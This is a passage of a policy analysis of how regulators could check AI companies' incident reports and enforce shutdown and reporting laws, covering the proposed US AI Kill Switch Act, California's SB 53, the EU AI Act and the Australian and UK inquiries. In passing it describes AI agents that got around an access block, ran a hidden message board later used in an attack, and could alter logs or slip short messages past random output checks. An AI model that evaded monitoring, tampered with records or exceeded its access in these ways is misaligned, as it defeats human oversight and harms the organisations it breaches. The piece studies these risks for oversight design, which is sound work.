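*Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, summarizes the 46 recommendations in the inquiry's final report. The committee wants to bar regulators from using the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. This partly answers the worry that punishment discourages disclosure, since a company's own report would not be the evidence against it. But investigators could still learn from a report where to look. Unless Parliament decides whether evidence found that way counts as independent,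 companies' lawyers will contest the point in every case.

None of this is law yet. The government had said it hoped to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a duty to report. At present, according to LBC, they alone decide whether to report.

### Evidence from outside the company's own account

A company's own report is a good place for a regulator to start, because the company knows what it asked the agent to do. But the regulator needs a way to check the report, and some methods are easier to tamper with than others.

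| Evidence | What it can show about a connection | Who could falsify or weaken it | Where it is available or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | The agent's task, its actions and the company's response | The company, by leaving things out | AI Kill Switch Act; California's SB 53; EU code of practice; Australian plans |
| Network logs | Addresses contacted, times and amounts of data | Network administrators, or an agent that controls the logging machine | Subpoena power in the AI Kill Switch Act |
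| Telemetry: activity data sent automatically to the regulator | The same details while they can still be acted on | The company, by omitting a machine from the feed | AI Kill Switch Act, to verify an order |
| On-site inspection | Cables, machines and settings on the day | The company, by changing them before or after the visit | AI Kill Switch Act, to verify an order |
| Outside audit | Whether staff followed procedures over several months | The company, by choosing a friendly auditor or withholding records | Obernolte-Trahan draft; state measures; White House accord |
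| Embedded evaluator | Daily decisions, including alarms that staff dismissed | The company, by restricting access | Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges; Australian inquiry |
| Whistleblower | Concealment, and what managers knew | The informant, through error or a grudge | California's SB 53; UK committee's proposals |

Under the US House text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary first issues an emergency order, and the company confirms that it has carried it out. The secretary must then verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. If the company sends no confirmation, the duty to verify never starts, though the company would risk a large fine. The bill creates no routine inspections that might discover an incident.

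The secretary could also demand sworn testimony and documents, including network logs, at any time. That power would be useful once officials suspected a breach, but in the Medicare case they had no reason to use it until the email arrived.

Even complete network logs from OpenAI would have shown only that an agent contacted a health statistics website, which its task probably called for. To see that the agent had gone around an access block, an investigator would need the record of its commands or the website's own logs. The developer doesn't control the website's logs, but an agent that can write files to a server may be able to alter records there too. A regulator should therefore compare the developer's records with the website's.

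The new department in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a broader role. The bill's sponsors want it to monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. Without a right of access to developers' infrastructure, it could monitor only what developers chose to send. Reports on the bill describe such a right, but the short summary from Sanders and Casar doesn't mention it.

### Auditors, evaluators and insiders

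Several American measures rely on outside auditors. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would license them. California plans a registry of auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also concerns audits of frontier developers. A registry can help keep out unqualified firms, but a registered auditor still needs a legal right to see the logs and, preferably, a client who cannot dismiss it for an unfavorable report.

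The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also includes an outside auditor. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which also promised internal controls and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so if an auditor reported an undeclared connection to a company, the company would have no enforceable duty to act on it.

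Annual audits would also miss much of what happens in sandboxes that staff keep rebuilding. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company day to day, would see more. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, an evaluator of this kind might have told the leaders handling the July warning what another OpenAI team already knew about the agents' message board. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access". It suggests that laboratories training models abroad could meet the same requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

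A company that voluntarily invites outside evaluators can withdraw the invitation, and evaluators who depend on it may hesitate to write a damaging report. OpenAI could redact the public summary of METR and Redwood's review of its monitoring. A law should guarantee evaluators' access and let them report directly to the regulator.

Britain has no such guarantee. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models, of independent verification and of mandatory reporting. The committee wants a new regulator that could require outside checks of companies' safety claims and pause risky training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. It also wants companies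 to report near misses. That would be valuable, because OpenAI's staff saw the message board in May, before it became part of an attack, and a report then could have served as a warning.

Whistleblowers matter most when a company knows about a breach and keeps quiet. Former employees told the British committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money can stop staff from speaking up. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report a serious danger to the public, but it targets catastrophic risks. An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August about a breach of some statistics files might not have qualified for protection. Protection should cover any incident the company would have to report, so that employees don't have to judge whether it was catastrophic enough.

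### Verifying traffic at the data centre

Inspectors could rely less on a company's cooperation if they measured the traffic themselves. They could, for example, put a *network tap*, a device that copies passing traffic, on each line that leaves the data centre. Most traffic is encrypted, so the tap would normally reveal the sender's and recipient's addresses, the time and the amount of data, but not the message. Network operators have used such equipment for decades to find faults and intruders. No AI regulator appears to have tested it against a developer that was trying to hide a connection.

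The tap works best with a simple rule. If the September search agent's environment was supposed to have no live connection, its first message to a public chatbot would have stood out immediately. It would have missed the problem in the Medicare case, because a visit to the website was not suspicious in itself. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared connections, such as a mobile modem or a link through a supplier's network.

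A second method checks whether the data leaving a model is the model's output. The developer records a fingerprint of every answer, and an inspector later picks some answers at random and reruns the model on the same inputs. If the results differ by more than rounding errors can explain, someone may have hidden other data in the traffic, such as pieces of the model's weights. Researchers have tried versions of this on openly available models, but no regulator seems to have run a public test at a frontier data centre.

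Random checks are good at detecting a large theft but bad at detecting a short message. A thief copying a trillion-parameter model would have to alter a great many answers, while an agent sending a single command would need to alter only one. If a fraction *f* of all answers has been altered and the inspector checks *n* answers at random, the chance of finding at least one altered answer is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one answer in 1,000 has been altered, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance of detection. If one in a million has been altered, the same number of checks gives a 0.3% chance.

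The hardware limits on outbound data in the SL5 draft are still a proposal, but they would need less checking because an inspector could confirm that the device is in place and check its setting.

### What a breach would cost

| Law or proposal | Sanction | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $2 million a day | Most violations, such as a late incident report | Bill |
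| AI Kill Switch Act | Up to $20 million a day | Violating the emergency provisions, including by ignoring an order | Bill |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | Failing to take part in the testing programme, or deploying without doing so | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Up to 20 years in prison for people; dissolution for companies | Violating or evading the ban or the pause | Bill |
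| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Breaches by large developers, including failure to report | In force |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, including refusing information or access | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. That is about $178 million a day. A daily fine of $20 million would take about 11% of daily revenue, and a daily fine of $2 million would take about 1%. A fine of 3% of $65 billion would be $1.95 billion, which is about 11 days' revenue or 98 days of the $20 million fine. The actual maximum under the EU's AI Act would be lower for a fast-growing company, because the Act uses turnover from the previous financial year.

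The smaller American fine would hardly affect a company of that size. If the bill had covered the Medicare breach, being two weeks late would have cost at most $28 million, or less than four hours' revenue at Anthropic's reported rate. The larger fine could also be too low in an emergency. If an order stopped a model that brought in more than 11% of the company's revenue, obeying could cost more in lost sales than the fine, though the company would save the cost of running the model. The secretary could ask the attorney general to go to court, and executives would be much less willing to defy a judge.

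Companies might also avoid fines because the bill forgives a "technical defect" that results in a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If a software fault made the shutdown switch fail when an emergency order arrived, the company might repair it four weeks later and argue that it had never broken the law. Congress should limit this clause to paperwork and exclude anything that delays an emergency order.

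Prosecutors could seldom use prison or dissolution to punish the kind of breach seen in 2026, though both would frighten companies. ABC News reports that prison terms of up to 20 years would apply "in some cases", but a jury would rarely send an engineer to prison for misunderstanding a network setting. These penalties make more sense against someone who deliberately trains a banned system in secret.

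Dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", would close a company permanently and cancel its charter, according to MeriTalk. American companies usually get their charters from a state, so a federal department would probably need a court's help. Closing the company would leave its weights behind, and its creditors would want to sell them. A law would have to settle who takes custody of them before the company ceases to exist.

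The same bill may allow a lesser penalty. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that any company building or selling advanced AI after the pause would need a charter from the new department. Suspending that charter until the company repaired its environment would hurt more than a daily fine but still be reversible.

### Who would be out of reach

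A regulator would lack most of its evidence when a breach involves an open-weight model, because the developer receives no logs from private copies and has nothing to report. Investigators would have to start from the victim's records and trace the traffic to a computer, as they do with other hacking. If the computer is rented, the hosting company can identify the customer but may not know which model is running.

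Officials face a legal obstacle when the host is in another country. The AI Kill Switch Act would let them investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", so they would often need the other government's help. A country has more influence over a foreign company when it can offer something the company wants. Kwon travelled to Sydney to answer the Australian inquiry's questions while OpenAI and Anthropic were both waiting for clearance of large data centres there, in which they would be the main buyers of computing power. A company with no customers or plans in Australia could have ignored the invitation.

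The AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold would exempt a start-up with little income from reporting, even if its agents could do as much damage as OpenAI's. Extending every duty to small companies would be expensive for them. A reporting duty alone would cost much less than audits and shutdown systems, and it could apply to anyone whose agent breaks into somebody else's computer.

Government systems are mostly outside these laws too. A public agency that runs a model for its own staff earns no revenue from it and is not a covered entity under the American bill. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Yet the UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident in July, and the public knows the details because the institute chose to publish them. A parliamentary committee with security clearance, or an independent inspector general, could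 receive incident reports when the details must stay secret.

### Secrecy and surveillance

Companies have good reasons to keep these records confidential. Network logs can reveal how a laboratory trains its models, and a description of an unfixed flaw could help the next attacker. A regulator that collected these records from every developer would also become an attractive target for attackers. The AI Kill Switch Act would therefore exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws.

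That protects trade secrets but could also hide a regulator's inaction. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to Washington under this bill, an Australian journalist could not have used those laws to obtain the report. Once the company had repaired the flaw, the government could instead publish a short notice giving the date, the type of incident and the number of organisations affected. It should tell the victims immediately.

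The privacy objection concerns customers. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a meeting held by the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on privacy and free expression. At the meeting, Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT, a digital-rights organisation, explained that AI companies may keep users' conversations and their inferences about those users. Agents may also have access to private email, screenshots and passwords. Police can ask a company to identify everyone who entered a particular prompt, before they have a suspect. American investigators used such a request to identify a ChatGPT user in a child-safety case. Abdalla considers that request properly limited but warns that others might not be.

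A regulator can avoid much of this by setting different rules for development and customer use. Logs from training and testing contain far fewer private conversations, and most of the breaches described here happened at those stages. For customers' agents, the regulator could require companies to keep addresses and times but not messages, and require officials to get a court order for anything more. Companies could also send the regulator a daily *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the day's logs. The regulator can't read the logs from the hash, but if someone later changes a line, the hash no longer matches. The hash can't show that the logs were complete when the company calculated it.

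These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. If companies must keep records longer, the police can request more of them, even if the AI regulator never looks at those records.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column about the Sanders-Casar bill, cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak as reasons to doubt federal competence, though it admits that they do not prove an AI regulator would fail. Its warning about politicisation is more serious, because a department that saw every laboratory's internal records would know which companies had broken a rule and could choose which of them to pursue. The British committee's proposal would divide this power. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.
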